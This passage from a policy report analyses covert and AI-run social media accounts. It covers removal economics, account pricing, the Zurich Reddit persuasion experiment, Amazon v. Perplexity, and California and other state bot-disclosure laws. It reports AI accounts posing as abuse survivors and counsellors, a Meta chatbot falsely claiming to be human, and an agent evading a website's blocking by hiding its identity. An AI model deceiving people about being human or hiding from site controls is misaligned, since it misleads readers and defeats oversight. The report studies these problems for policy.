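The NATO results allow a rough comparison. If a platform removes a share r of accounts within 35 days and each account's daily chance of removal is constant, that chance is 1 − (1 − r)^(1/35). The last column below shows how much a 50-cent account would have to earn each day to cover its cost.

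| Platform | Removed after five weeks | Implied daily chance of removal | Break-even earnings per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 8.8% | 4.4 cents |
| X | 82% | 4.8% | 2.4 cents |
| YouTube and Bluesky | 55% | 2.3% | 1.1 cents |
| Facebook | 39% | 1.4% | 0.7 cents |
| Instagram | 22% | 0.7% | 0.4 cents |
| TikTok | 4% | 0.1% | 0.06 cents |

Not even VKontakte reached 10%. These are crude estimates, because platforms often remove accounts in sweeps and may catch new accounts faster than old ones. An operator who earns 5 cents a day would make a profit even if a platform removed 82% of fake accounts in five weeks.

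At actual market prices, the problem is worse. If the account costs only 10 cents, the platform needs more than a 50% chance of removing it each day to make it unprofitable. If it costs one cent, it pays for itself on the first day and later removal can't make it unprofitable, so the platform has to stop it before it is of any use to its operator. Meta says it blocks millions of attempts to create fake accounts every day and catches millions more, often within minutes. It leaves the blocked attempts out of its removal figures, although blocking them may deter operators more than many of the removals it counts.

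Raising the price of an account would also help. If X added a one-dollar fee to a 50-cent account, the required chance of removal would fall from 10% to 3.3%. X's existing enforcement, with an estimated 4.8% chance of removal, would then be enough to matter, even if fake accounts remained affordable.

Removing whole networks has a similar effect. Suppose an operator runs forty accounts, and each has a 1% chance of detection per day. If the platform removes only the account it detects, the other 39 keep running. If detecting one account lets it link and remove all forty, the operator has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99^40) of losing them all each day. This assumes that the platform detects each account independently and never misses a link, so a real operator's risk would be lower.

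A ban costs the marketing firm behind Dana far more than it costs someone who buys accounts by the thousand. If the firm spends $200 on building her following and earns $4 a day from her recommendations, a daily removal chance of just over 2% would make her unprofitable. But with a person running the account, Dana may face less than a 2% chance of removal per month.

The calculation applies best to operators who want to make money. A government that uses the football-fan account to praise a candidate may accept losses indefinitely, and AI reduces those losses by writing the posts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues calculated that €10 could buy thousands of AI-generated images or hundreds of videos.

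### What governments can do to the price

Rules outside the platforms may affect what an account costs. In the Cambridge data, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to SIM costs and photo ID requirements. These requirements also make it harder for honest people to get an anonymous phone number.

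A single country's measures have limited effect, because someone can register a Facebook account in a country where that is cheap and use it to comment on politics in a country where it is expensive. WhatsApp and Telegram make this harder by showing phone numbers, so an operator who wants to look local needs a local number. Researchers found that account prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram in the 30 days before 61 national elections. They found no link between elections and prices for platforms like Facebook and Instagram.

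The United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers. Sellers operating from Russia kept offering numbers from other countries.

Governments can also trace payments to sellers. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced the ten cryptocurrency payments that the NATO researchers had made. Four led to wallets it could tie to a seller, and one of those wallets had received about $265,000 in roughly two years. The other six went into services that mix many customers' money. Investigators could trace those payments further only if the services cooperated or could be legally compelled to hand over their records.

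## Legal demands and lawsuits against operators

A lawsuit can cost an operator far more than losing an account, which may cost a few cents, but the platform has to know whom to sue. The best-known legal threat over undisclosed AI accounts was Reddit's, against University of Zurich researchers who had used AI to argue with strangers on r/changemyview, a community of nearly four million users. Reddit knew who was responsible because the researchers had come forward themselves.

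### The Zurich experiment

Members of r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind, which gave the researchers a way to measure persuasion. The researchers ran 34 accounts. The Decoder reports that their 1,783 comments over about four months earned 137 deltas.

*Can AI Change Your View* (2025), a draft paper, describes how the researchers produced each comment. A language model first screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. Software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model read the last 100 posts and comments by the post's author and guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the "community aligned" condition, the reply came from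 a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed the comments to keep out harmful or unethical content.

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
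|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalised and generic results are too close to tell apart. Guessing people's ethnicity and politics was the most intrusive part of the experiment, and it brought no clear benefit.

The AI comments did far better than the human ones, but skill at arguing may not explain the whole gap. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, points to a prompt that let the model make up a persona and past experiences. Honest human commenters can't offer a fitting life story in every discussion.

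The sample is also a problem, because the accounts commented on 1,061 posts but the researchers dropped those no longer online, leaving 478. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* criticises the study for failing to control for deleted posts, bots and trolls. Dividing all 137 deltas by the 1,783 comments gives a success rate of 7.7%, less than half the rate in the two best conditions but still well above the human baseline. This comparison is rough because the total probably includes several comments in the same discussion.

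The community's moderators listed some of the invented identities in a public post, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One comment described in the first person how a 22-year-old woman had targeted the writer when he was 15.

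These accounts closely resemble Dana's. The researchers told the moderators that they had not written any of the comments themselves but had manually checked each one for harm. The researchers still approved the invented abuse survivor, so human approval did not prevent the deception.

### What Reddit caught and what it missed

Some reports say that spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, while others say the experiment went undetected. Statements from the people involved largely reconcile the two versions.

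The researchers gave the moderators a list of accounts that were still active and a list of those Reddit had already removed for violating its terms of service. The moderators published the active list, which has 13 names. If there were 34 accounts, Reddit had removed the other 21 before the public heard about the experiment. The moderators describe these as removals, not shadowbans, and don't mention what triggered them.

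Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company learned of the experiment only after it had run, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit's systems had removed most of the accounts one by one but had not connected them to the remaining 13 or to a university. The researchers said no user had suggested that AI wrote the comments.

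### From complaint to legal demands

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025 and apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to oppose publication, apologise publicly and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. They also objected that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" in its approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

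The commission replied that it had given the principal investigator a formal warning and would examine such studies more strictly, but had no legal authority to block publication. The university also defended the project, saying that the risks to users were minimal, the insights were important, and suppressing the paper would be disproportionate.

On 26 April, the moderators told their users about the experiment. Two days later, Lee called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", as quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the research team.

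The researchers then apologised, promised not to publish the results and permanently stopped using the data. A university official confirmed the warning to Retraction Watch, whose *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* also reports that the researchers did not heed the ethics committee's non-binding recommendations.

Reddit does not appear to have sued, and it may have had little reason to once the researchers decided not to publish the paper. The moderators had privately asked for this and been refused. It took publicity and a legal threat to change the outcome, but the two came within days of each other, so it is unclear how much the threat contributed.

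### What a platform can claim

Reddit did not publish its demands, so their legal basis has to be partly inferred. Lee pointed to the user agreement, which makes breach of contract the obvious claim. Everyone who opens an account accepts Reddit's terms. Reddit also requires users to follow community rules, and the researchers had admitted in writing to breaking the community's rules.

Reddit would have found it easier to prove the breach than to prove damages. Courts generally award damages for breach of contract to compensate the party that sues, so Reddit would have had to show how much the 1,783 comments had cost it. It could have claimed the cost of investigating and cleaning up, but not damages for the distress of a rape survivor who had confided in a machine, because that loss was not Reddit's own. A court might have ordered the team to stay off the site. The moderators most wanted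 to stop the team from publishing, but US courts are much more reluctant to order that.

Computer-access law is a more serious threat because it can carry criminal penalties. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a protected computer without authorisation. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that a company suing under it must show, among other things, a loss of at least $5,000.

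The leading case on social media accounts is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place, and it logged in to Facebook with its users' permission. The court held that breaking a website's terms does not alone violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). But Power Ventures kept accessing Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network addresses, and the court held that this continued access was without authorisation.

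Under that rule, the order of events matters, and the Zurich team had apparently received no such letter while it was posting. Reddit could still argue that each removal withdrew its permission and that the researchers kept posting from their other accounts. It is doubtful whether automated removals give clear enough notice, and shadowbans give none.

Unfair competition law applies to deception in business, so it suits a claim against the firm behind Dana if she recommends a blood pressure monitor while posing as a nurse. A rival manufacturer that loses sales may have a better claim than the platform. The law is poorly suited to a claim against the Zurich researchers, who weren't selling anything.

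If the platform doesn't know who runs an account, it can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to issue subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence. With subpoenas, the platform can trace a network address to the company that rented out the server, then get a name or payment card details from that company. US judges often want some evidence of wrongdoing first, because unmasking an innocent person can't be undone.

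| Tool | Identifiable university | Anonymous foreign operator |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Easy to prove the breach, hard to prove damages | Same claim, but a judgment may be impossible to collect |
| Computer-access statute | Weak unless the team continues after a clear warning | Stronger if the operator keeps returning after bans, but just as hard to collect |
| Unfair competition | Poor fit, because nothing is for sale | Fits sellers and scammers, not a government's propaganda |
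| Subpoena to unmask | Unnecessary | Essential, but may end at a foreign company or an untraceable payment |

A foreign operator who ignores the lawsuit loses by default. The judgment can still be useful if it lets the platform take over a web address or freeze money held by an American payment company. It may have no effect on someone who runs the football fan account from abroad on a rented server and pays in cryptocurrency. The payment trail can end quickly, as it did for most of the NATO researchers' payments.

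Dana's operator has much more to fear from legal action because it is a marketing firm, with an office, a bank account and clients who might not want to be named in a complaint. But Reddit or Instagram would first have to discover that Dana isn't a real person.

### Suits over fake accounts

Platforms have sued over fake accounts for years, mostly targeting businesses that supply the accounts or use them to collect data.

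In 2012, Twitter sued several alleged spammers and makers of software that automates spam. In 2019, Facebook and Instagram sued four companies and three people in China for promoting the sale of fake accounts, likes and followers. Platforms have good reason to sue suppliers, because one seller may serve thousands of operators. Public authorities have also pursued such sellers.

LinkedIn's lawsuits show what a platform can achieve by identifying the operators of fake accounts. In 2014, it sued unknown defendants who had registered thousands of fake accounts to copy members' profiles, using computers rented from Amazon. LinkedIn later named the company behind the recruiting tool HiringSolved, and the company settled. In January 2025, LinkedIn sued the operators of Proxycurl, a data service that it accused of using hundreds of thousands of fake accounts. Deleting those accounts had only slowed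 the business, but the lawsuit led Proxycurl to announce its closure six months later.

All these defendants had a business to lose. They sold a product under a brand name so that customers could find them, which meant the platform could find them too. A covert influence network avoids this exposure.

The harm in these cases also differs from the harm Dana does. LinkedIn objected to the copying of its members' data, and Facebook to a trade in accounts and the misuse of its trademarks. A platform can fairly easily connect such conduct to its own costs. An invented nurse harms the readers who trust her, not the platform, which might even earn money from the attention she attracts. Relying on platforms to sue will therefore tend to protect readers only where their interests match the platform's.

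### Amazon v. Perplexity

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, has come closest to deciding whether a website can require an AI agent to identify itself. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. The case concerns disclosure to the website, whereas Dana's and the football fan's readers need to be told directly. But a social platform that wants agents to carry a label faces the same legal problem as Amazon, because it too has to enforce a condition it wrote itself.

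Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to interact with its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have its assistant use an identifying "user-agent string", a line of text that a browser sends to a website to show what software is visiting. The string would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

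Amazon says it requires all AI agents to act transparently in its store, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. It also says that it put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet on 19 August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it. On 31 October, Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop and accusing it of intentionally evading identification. Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and California's equivalent statute. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) describes Amazon's central accusation as computer fraud by failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

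On 9 March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The judge found that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the account holders had given theirs. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) note that stays kept the order from taking effect while Perplexity appealed.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction, for reasons McCarthy (2026) sets out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person or company. On that reading, the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't access anything in the legal sense. The users access Amazon from their own computers, and Perplexity merely supplies the tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's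 theory could turn ordinary customers into criminals for using an agent.

The court ruled only on the meaning of "access" on the facts before it and did not decide whether agents may hide what they are. It also left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the court left its decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then shifted to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

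Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords. Customers who tried to use Muse saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The wording matters because, after the August ruling, Amazon's clearest agreement is with its customers.

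That puts Amazon in an awkward position, since few shops want to sue their customers. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, sees a difficult trade-off. If courts strictly enforce every website's terms, people could face serious liability for visiting a site without studying them. But Amazon had stated very clearly that it didn't want these agents, and Goldman asks why the law shouldn't respect that.

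A social platform has less reason to hesitate to sue, because the user it would sue is the operator. The August ruling helps companies that supply AI agents, but it does little to protect a person who tells an agent to pose as a football fan on Facebook, because that person is the one accessing Facebook. An operator who returns after a ban and a warning letter looks more like Power Ventures than Perplexity. Goldman expects courts to examine more closely what AI providers do to help their users, and a provider that does enough might become the responsible party. IntelEye bought the accounts and deployed the agents, so it would have trouble arguing that it only supplied a tool.

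### The effect on research

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, and the American Civil Liberties Union supported Perplexity on appeal. They argued, as summarised in the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), that Amazon's interpretation of computer crime law would discourage public-interest journalism and research. Journalists and academics also use automated tools to gather information from websites whose owners would prefer not to be studied.

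Earlier disputes give researchers reason to fear legal action from platforms. In 2020, Facebook told researchers at New York University to shut down a browser extension that volunteers used to share the political ads they saw. It disabled the researchers' accounts the following year. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform, and accused it of breaking X's terms by collecting posts automatically. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 after concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. Even a group that wins has to pay lawyers, and a doctoral student who receives a legal demand from a platform may choose another topic.

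The best evidence on how well platforms enforce their rules comes from researchers who broke those rules. Radivojevic and colleagues ran undeclared bots, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake engagement. A platform could sue either team for breach of contract, which would leave the public relying on the companies' own counts of removed accounts. Limiting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) protects researchers only partly, because the Ninth Circuit left websites free to enforce their terms.

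Defenders of Reddit's response reply that the Zurich team was experimenting on people who had not agreed to take part, not auditing a platform. Some of those people shared personal experiences with accounts whose own stories were made up. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, who speak for a coalition that defends independent research on technology, also call the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*.

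The researchers answered that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They wanted to measure covert persuasion, and people argue differently if they know they are talking to a machine. The moderators responded that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the subreddit, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. An offline test can't show how a poster reacts to a live reply, but the Zurich draft did not show that this added realism justified deceiving hundreds of people. The moderators also feared that publication would reward the team and encourage others to do the same.

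Consent is a good basis for distinguishing the cases ethically, but not under contract law. Radivojevic and colleagues' bots did not reply to anyone, while the Zurich accounts posted invented stories of sexual abuse to win arguments. A platform's terms may prohibit both, and the platform decides which team to send a legal demand. It has a commercial reason to target researchers whose audit embarrasses it, whether or not any user was harmed.

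Platforms could limit that discretion by promising not to sue researchers for opening test accounts if the researchers have an independent ethics review, don't interact with users without their consent, and report what they find. The 2024 test of eight platforms could have met those conditions, but the Zurich experiment could not.

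## California's bot disclosure law and other US rules

California's bot law prohibits deceiving the reader, whereas platforms sue operators mainly to protect their own businesses. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), usually called SB 1001, took effect on 1 July 2019. Its central provision is one long sentence, but several guides misstate what it covers.

### What a prosecutor must prove

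A public prosecutor, who would bring a civil case, has to show that:

1. the defendant used a bot, meaning an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person";
2. the bot communicated or interacted online with someone in California;
3. the defendant intended to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity;
4. the defendant did this in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication; and
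5. the aim was to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

The defendant can be an individual, a company or a government. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* points out that it is often impossible to tell where an online reader is, so an operator can't easily exclude Californians.

The law requires intent to deceive people about the content of a message, as well as intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. Suppose account D, the football fan run by an unsupervised AI agent, posts that a candidate voted to fund the new stadium. If that is true, the post misleads readers about who is speaking but arguably not about what it says. The prosecutor would have a better case if the bot falsely claimed to have stood beside the candidate at every home game for twenty years. A court could decide that "content" includes the speaker's identity, but then the separate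 requirement about artificial identity would be redundant. In *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (Association of Business Trial Lawyers, 2019), the lawyer Richard Schwartz also finds two distinct requirements of intent.

The act's prohibition applies to any public-facing website or app, so it covers a bot on a hospital forum with 3,000 members. Schwartz is less reliable on this point, limiting the act to social media platforms with at least 10 million users. EFF, a digital rights group that negotiated changes to the bill, describes it similarly. The enacted text defines "online platform" with that threshold, but it uses the term only in a clause stating that platforms have no duties.

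The drafting history probably explains the mistake. In June 2018, the bill defined a bot as an account "on an online platform". On 24 August, the California Legislature deleted those words and, in the same amendment, added the 10-million threshold to the definition of a platform. Anyone who combined the old definition with the new threshold would conclude that small sites were exempt. In 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mistakenly presented the June 2018 definition as existing law.

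### Disclosure as a defence

An operator who discloses that an account is a bot can't be liable under SB 1001, though the act doesn't directly require anyone to label a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot interacts with.

Earlier drafts of the law were much more specific. They allowed the phrases "is a bot" and "auto-generated", required text that stood out from its surroundings, and required video disclosures to stay on screen for at least four seconds. Without those details, operators have to guess what counts as adequate disclosure. Schwartz thinks a notice in the account's name or biography would probably be enough. That seems doubtful for an account like D, which comments under other people's posts, because most readers will see the comment without opening the profile.

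The defence also depends on who makes the disclosure, since the act protects a person who "discloses that it is a bot". If Reddit discovers an unregistered bot and labels it, readers learn that it's a bot, but it isn't clear that the operator can use the defence.

Cooley's *California Regulates Online Bots* explains that disclosing a bot is no defense under other laws. Using a clearly labeled bot to lie about the accuracy of a blood pressure monitor can still break California's rules on unfair competition.

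### The platform duty that disappeared

The version of SB 1001 that State Senator Bob Hertzberg put forward in March 2018 would have required platforms with at least 50 million monthly US users to let people report suspected bots and to investigate each report within 72 hours, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018). Platforms would then have had to decide whether to label or remove the account, and send the Attorney General regular reports on what they did.

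Legislators also considered stronger duties for platforms. According to Techwire, an earlier version of the bill would have required social media sites to identify bots without waiting for user reports. A rival bill, AB 1950, would have required platforms to label automated accounts and link each one to a natural person. X now has a similar requirement for developers, but this is its own policy, which it can drop.

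| Version of SB 1001 | What counts as a bot | Platform's duty | Purpose the operator must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Software that a reasonable person can't recognise as artificial | Investigate user reports within 72 hours; report regularly to the Attorney General | To mislead |
| May 2018 | An account that is automated or imitates a person's | Investigate within 72 hours; report to the Attorney General on request | To mislead about artificial identity |
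| June 2018 | An automated account on a platform that imitates a person's | None | To deceive in order to sell something or influence a vote |
| August 2018, later enacted | An automated account run wholly or almost wholly without a person | None | To deceive in order to sell something or influence a vote |

The state Senate approved the bill 26 to 10 with the 72-hour duty still in it. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Association opposed it. On 21 June, after the bill had moved to the Assembly, the Legislature removed the provisions on user reports, investigations and reports to the Attorney General. Hertzberg said he had narrowed the bill to address concerns, according to Capital Public Radio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead in California Legislature but Not Without Opposition* (2018). The Assembly passed the final text 64 to 14 and the Senate 32 to 7,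 as LegiScan's *CA SB1001* (2018) records.

EFF had practical objections as well as free-speech ones. A platform could have met the 72-hour deadline by deleting every reported account, so it would have had little reason to check carefully. Its systems might have mistaken a disabled person who dictates posts for a bot, because dictated text arrives without normal keystrokes. Trolls could also have reported their opponents. These fears were reasonable. Participants in the experiment with adaptive bots had trouble identifying them, so platforms handling thousands of user reports within three days would probably have removed many accounts wrongly.

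But the objections apply much less to the reports for the Attorney General. A state official could have learned from them how many notices a platform received and how it responded, without making the platform remove anyone. Reddit now does much of what the bill would have required, but SB 1001 gives no California official a right to see the results.

### The four accounts under the final text

| Account | Automated, without a person's involvement? | Hides that it is artificial? | Deceives about content? | Aims at a sale or vote? | Breaks SB 1001? |
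|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: declared river-level bot | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| B: engineer drafting with AI | No | She doesn't disclose the AI | No | No | No |
| C: Dana recommending a blood pressure monitor | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| D: football fan praising a candidate before an election | Yes | Yes | Depends on the post | Yes | Yes, if the post deceives about content |
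| D: football fan arguing about a war | Yes | Yes | Depends on the post | No | No |

Dana, the invented nurse, probably falls outside the law because a marketing employee approves and publishes her posts. A prosecutor could argue that AI-written posts are "not the result of a person", even if a person publishes them. But the account must also be automated, and Dana's employee logs in and posts by hand. The argument would be stronger if software published the posts and the employee only approved them fifty at a time with one click. No court appears to have decided how much human involvement is enough.

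Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, predicted this problem on 30 August 2018, the day the Assembly passed the bill. It supported Hertzberg's aims but opposed the final text, arguing that people still largely ran most fraudulent accounts, and gave the example of someone who runs 100 accounts as a full-time job. It wanted the law to target artificial amplification, whether by software or by people. AI now writes the posts, but an operator can still keep an account outside the law's definition of a bot by paying someone to publish them.

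D is clearly a bot, and its operator's instruction to write like a local football fan would be good evidence of intent to mislead. If D posts praise for a candidate in the month before an election, the prosecutor can also show an aim to influence a vote. That aim would be harder to prove if D had posted the praise a year earlier.

The act doesn't apply if the same account argues about a war, vaccines or hospital policy without trying to sell anything or affect an election. It doesn't even cover a campaign to pressure legislators before they vote on a bill, because that isn't a vote in an election. It also wouldn't cover the Zurich researchers' accounts. The accounts that X linked to China, which tried to manipulate the US debate over AI and energy, wouldn't be covered either unless a prosecutor could connect them to an election.

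This is a serious gap in a disclosure law because people also form political opinions between elections. A covert operator could spend two years building an audience for an invented fan, then stop before the campaign begins. SB 1001 might never apply to that account, though a platform's ban on deceptive identities could apply the whole time.

### A law without its own penalty

SB 1001 sets no penalty and doesn't name anyone to enforce it. Prosecutors have to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A business that breaks SB 1001 commits an unlawful practice, and Perkins Coie explains that the Attorney General can then seek up to $2,500 per violation. District attorneys and some city and county lawyers can also sue. Courts can order the business to stop and return money.

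Private individuals have fewer options. Schwartz expects courts to reject private suits based on SB 1001 alone, because the legislature gave no sign that it wanted them. Someone who bought a useless blood pressure monitor on a bot's advice could still sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires a loss of money or property, or bring an ordinary fraud claim. A voter deceived by the football fan would struggle to show a financial loss.

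Public prosecutors have a different problem with election bots, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices and a foreign government or a volunteer may not be running a business. A consultancy that charges a campaign for fake supporters would be a better target. The act formally covers elections, but the penalties it borrows from the Unfair Competition Law suit commercial deception much better. In *People v. Robots*, a proposed roadmap for enforcing the act, Stricke (2020) also considered commercial cases the most likely to succeed.

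In those cases, the penalty could deter operators much more than losing an account would. For an operator who paid 50 cents for an account, a 1% chance of a $2,500 penalty adds an expected cost of $25, or fifty times the account's price. If a court treated each deceptive comment as a separate violation, 500 comments could bring penalties of up to $1.25 million.

No public enforcement action under SB 1001 appears to have been reported since it took effect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis of a bill to strengthen the act describes the act's terms but cites no case brought under it. Prosecutors may have sent warning letters or reached settlements that attracted no attention. The act may also have persuaded legitimate companies to label their customer service bots, which wouldn't show up in court records. But with no reported cases, operators who already hide from platforms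 have had little reason to fear the law.

The legislature expected little enforcement. Schwartz cites an Assembly estimate that investigating and prosecuting violations would cost the state's Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, which he takes to mean less than one full-time lawyer a year. That amount could pay for a case against a marketing firm with an office in Los Angeles, but tracing a foreign operator through rented servers and cryptocurrency payments would quickly use it up.

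California may be adding some of the missing expertise. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's many recent AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. They will have to divide their time between undisclosed bots and other AI issues.

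### AB 410 and the attempt to close the gaps

In February 2025, Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced a much broader bill. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), or AB 410, anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it:

- disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person;
- truthfully answered any later question about whether it was a bot or a human; and
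- didn't try to mislead anyone about being a bot.

The bill would have applied even without a sale, an election or deception about content. It would have covered the football-fan account arguing about a war, and a prosecutor wouldn't have had to prove the operator's motive.

The duty to answer truthfully would have mattered even for labelled bots. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes *Wired*'s test of "Max", a Meta chatbot modelled on the chef Roy Choi. Meta displayed a notice that the messages were AI-generated, but when reporters asked Max whether it was an AI, it replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" That reply would have broken AB 410, even though the notice might well satisfy SB 1001.

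Wilson's bill also had a direct penalty of $1,000 per violation. That is less than the $2,500 available under the Unfair Competition Law, but prosecutors wouldn't have had to show a business practice.

The bill would still not have covered Dana, this time because Wilson explicitly agreed to exempt bots with human oversight. The Assembly committee explained that this matched a 2024 law on AI-written messages to patients, which doesn't require a clinic to label a message if a licensed health care provider has read or reviewed it. That makes sense in a clinic, because the provider is real, has a licence to lose and can correct bad advice. The bill treated review by Dana's approver as oversight too, although the approver has none of these qualities and is helping to deceive her readers.

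Another change in AB 410 could have weakened the existing law. The bill would have redefined a bot as an automated account that a reasonable person could believe is human and whose actions or posts are substantially all the output of generative AI. The new definition would also have applied to SB 1001's prohibition, which the bill kept. SB 1001 can now cover a scripted bot that spreads prewritten lies before an election, but such a bot would seem to fall outside the law under the new definition.

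AB 410 would also have repealed the clause that says platforms have no duties. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, welcomed the repeal as the end of an exemption. The Assembly committee said more narrowly that platforms would have to disclose bots they used themselves. Removing the clause would not have restored the 72-hour duty or required platforms to search for other people's bots.

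LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 on 3 June 2025 and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13 to 0 in July. Microsoft supported it, and the Judiciary Committee listed no opponents, although EFF and Oakland Privacy had raised objections in the Assembly.

AB 410 then reached the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state. According to the committee's analysis, new penalties could lead to more lawsuits, and an eight-hour court day costs about $10,500 in staff workload. The Department of Justice expected no significant cost from this bill alone. On 29 August, the committee held the bill under submission, which stopped it without a full Senate vote.

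AB 410 does not appear to have advanced any further. GovBuddy, a bill tracker, still listed it in Senate Appropriations in late August 2026, just before the deadline for passing bills that year. Unfinished bills lapse when California's two-year session ends, and the session ended on 30 November. To revive AB 410, a legislator would have to introduce a new bill in the session that opens on 7 December.

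### Other state laws

New Jersey adopted a bot law in January 2020. Violations are easier to prove than under California's law because New Jersey doesn't require proof that the operator meant to deceive anyone. The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 486* (2019) defines a bot as an automated account whose actions or posts are all or substantially all "not directly generated by a live natural person". It requires disclosure at the outset when someone uses a bot to sell or advertise goods or property, or to solicit support for a candidate, party or public question in an election.

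The football fan would break New Jersey's law by asking for votes without disclosing that it is an AI account, even if everything else it posted about the candidate were true. Dana's case is less clear-cut than it is under California's law. AI, rather than a live person, directly generates her recommendations, but a court might still decide that an account with a human publisher isn't automated. New Jersey's law doesn't cover arguments about a war either.

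The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists Utah, New York, California and Maine among the states that introduced or enacted chatbot bills in 2025. Most of these laws concern services that people knowingly visit, such as a shop's help desk or a companion app, but a few could apply to social media accounts.

Maine's law applies most directly to undisclosed accounts that sell things. It prohibits using an AI chatbot in trade in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear notice. If D praised a blood pressure monitor and answered buyers' questions, it could break this rule even without proof of the operator's intent. Utah generally requires a business to disclose generative AI in a consumer transaction when the customer clearly asks, which gives less protection to customers who don't suspect they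 are dealing with AI.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, might cover the AI-run accounts that flirt with strangers on X. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) describes the law's target as AI systems that can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, which a flirting agent might do. But the duties fall on companies that offer a companion chatbot platform to users, and it isn't clear that someone who secretly runs a chatbot through an X account offers one. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

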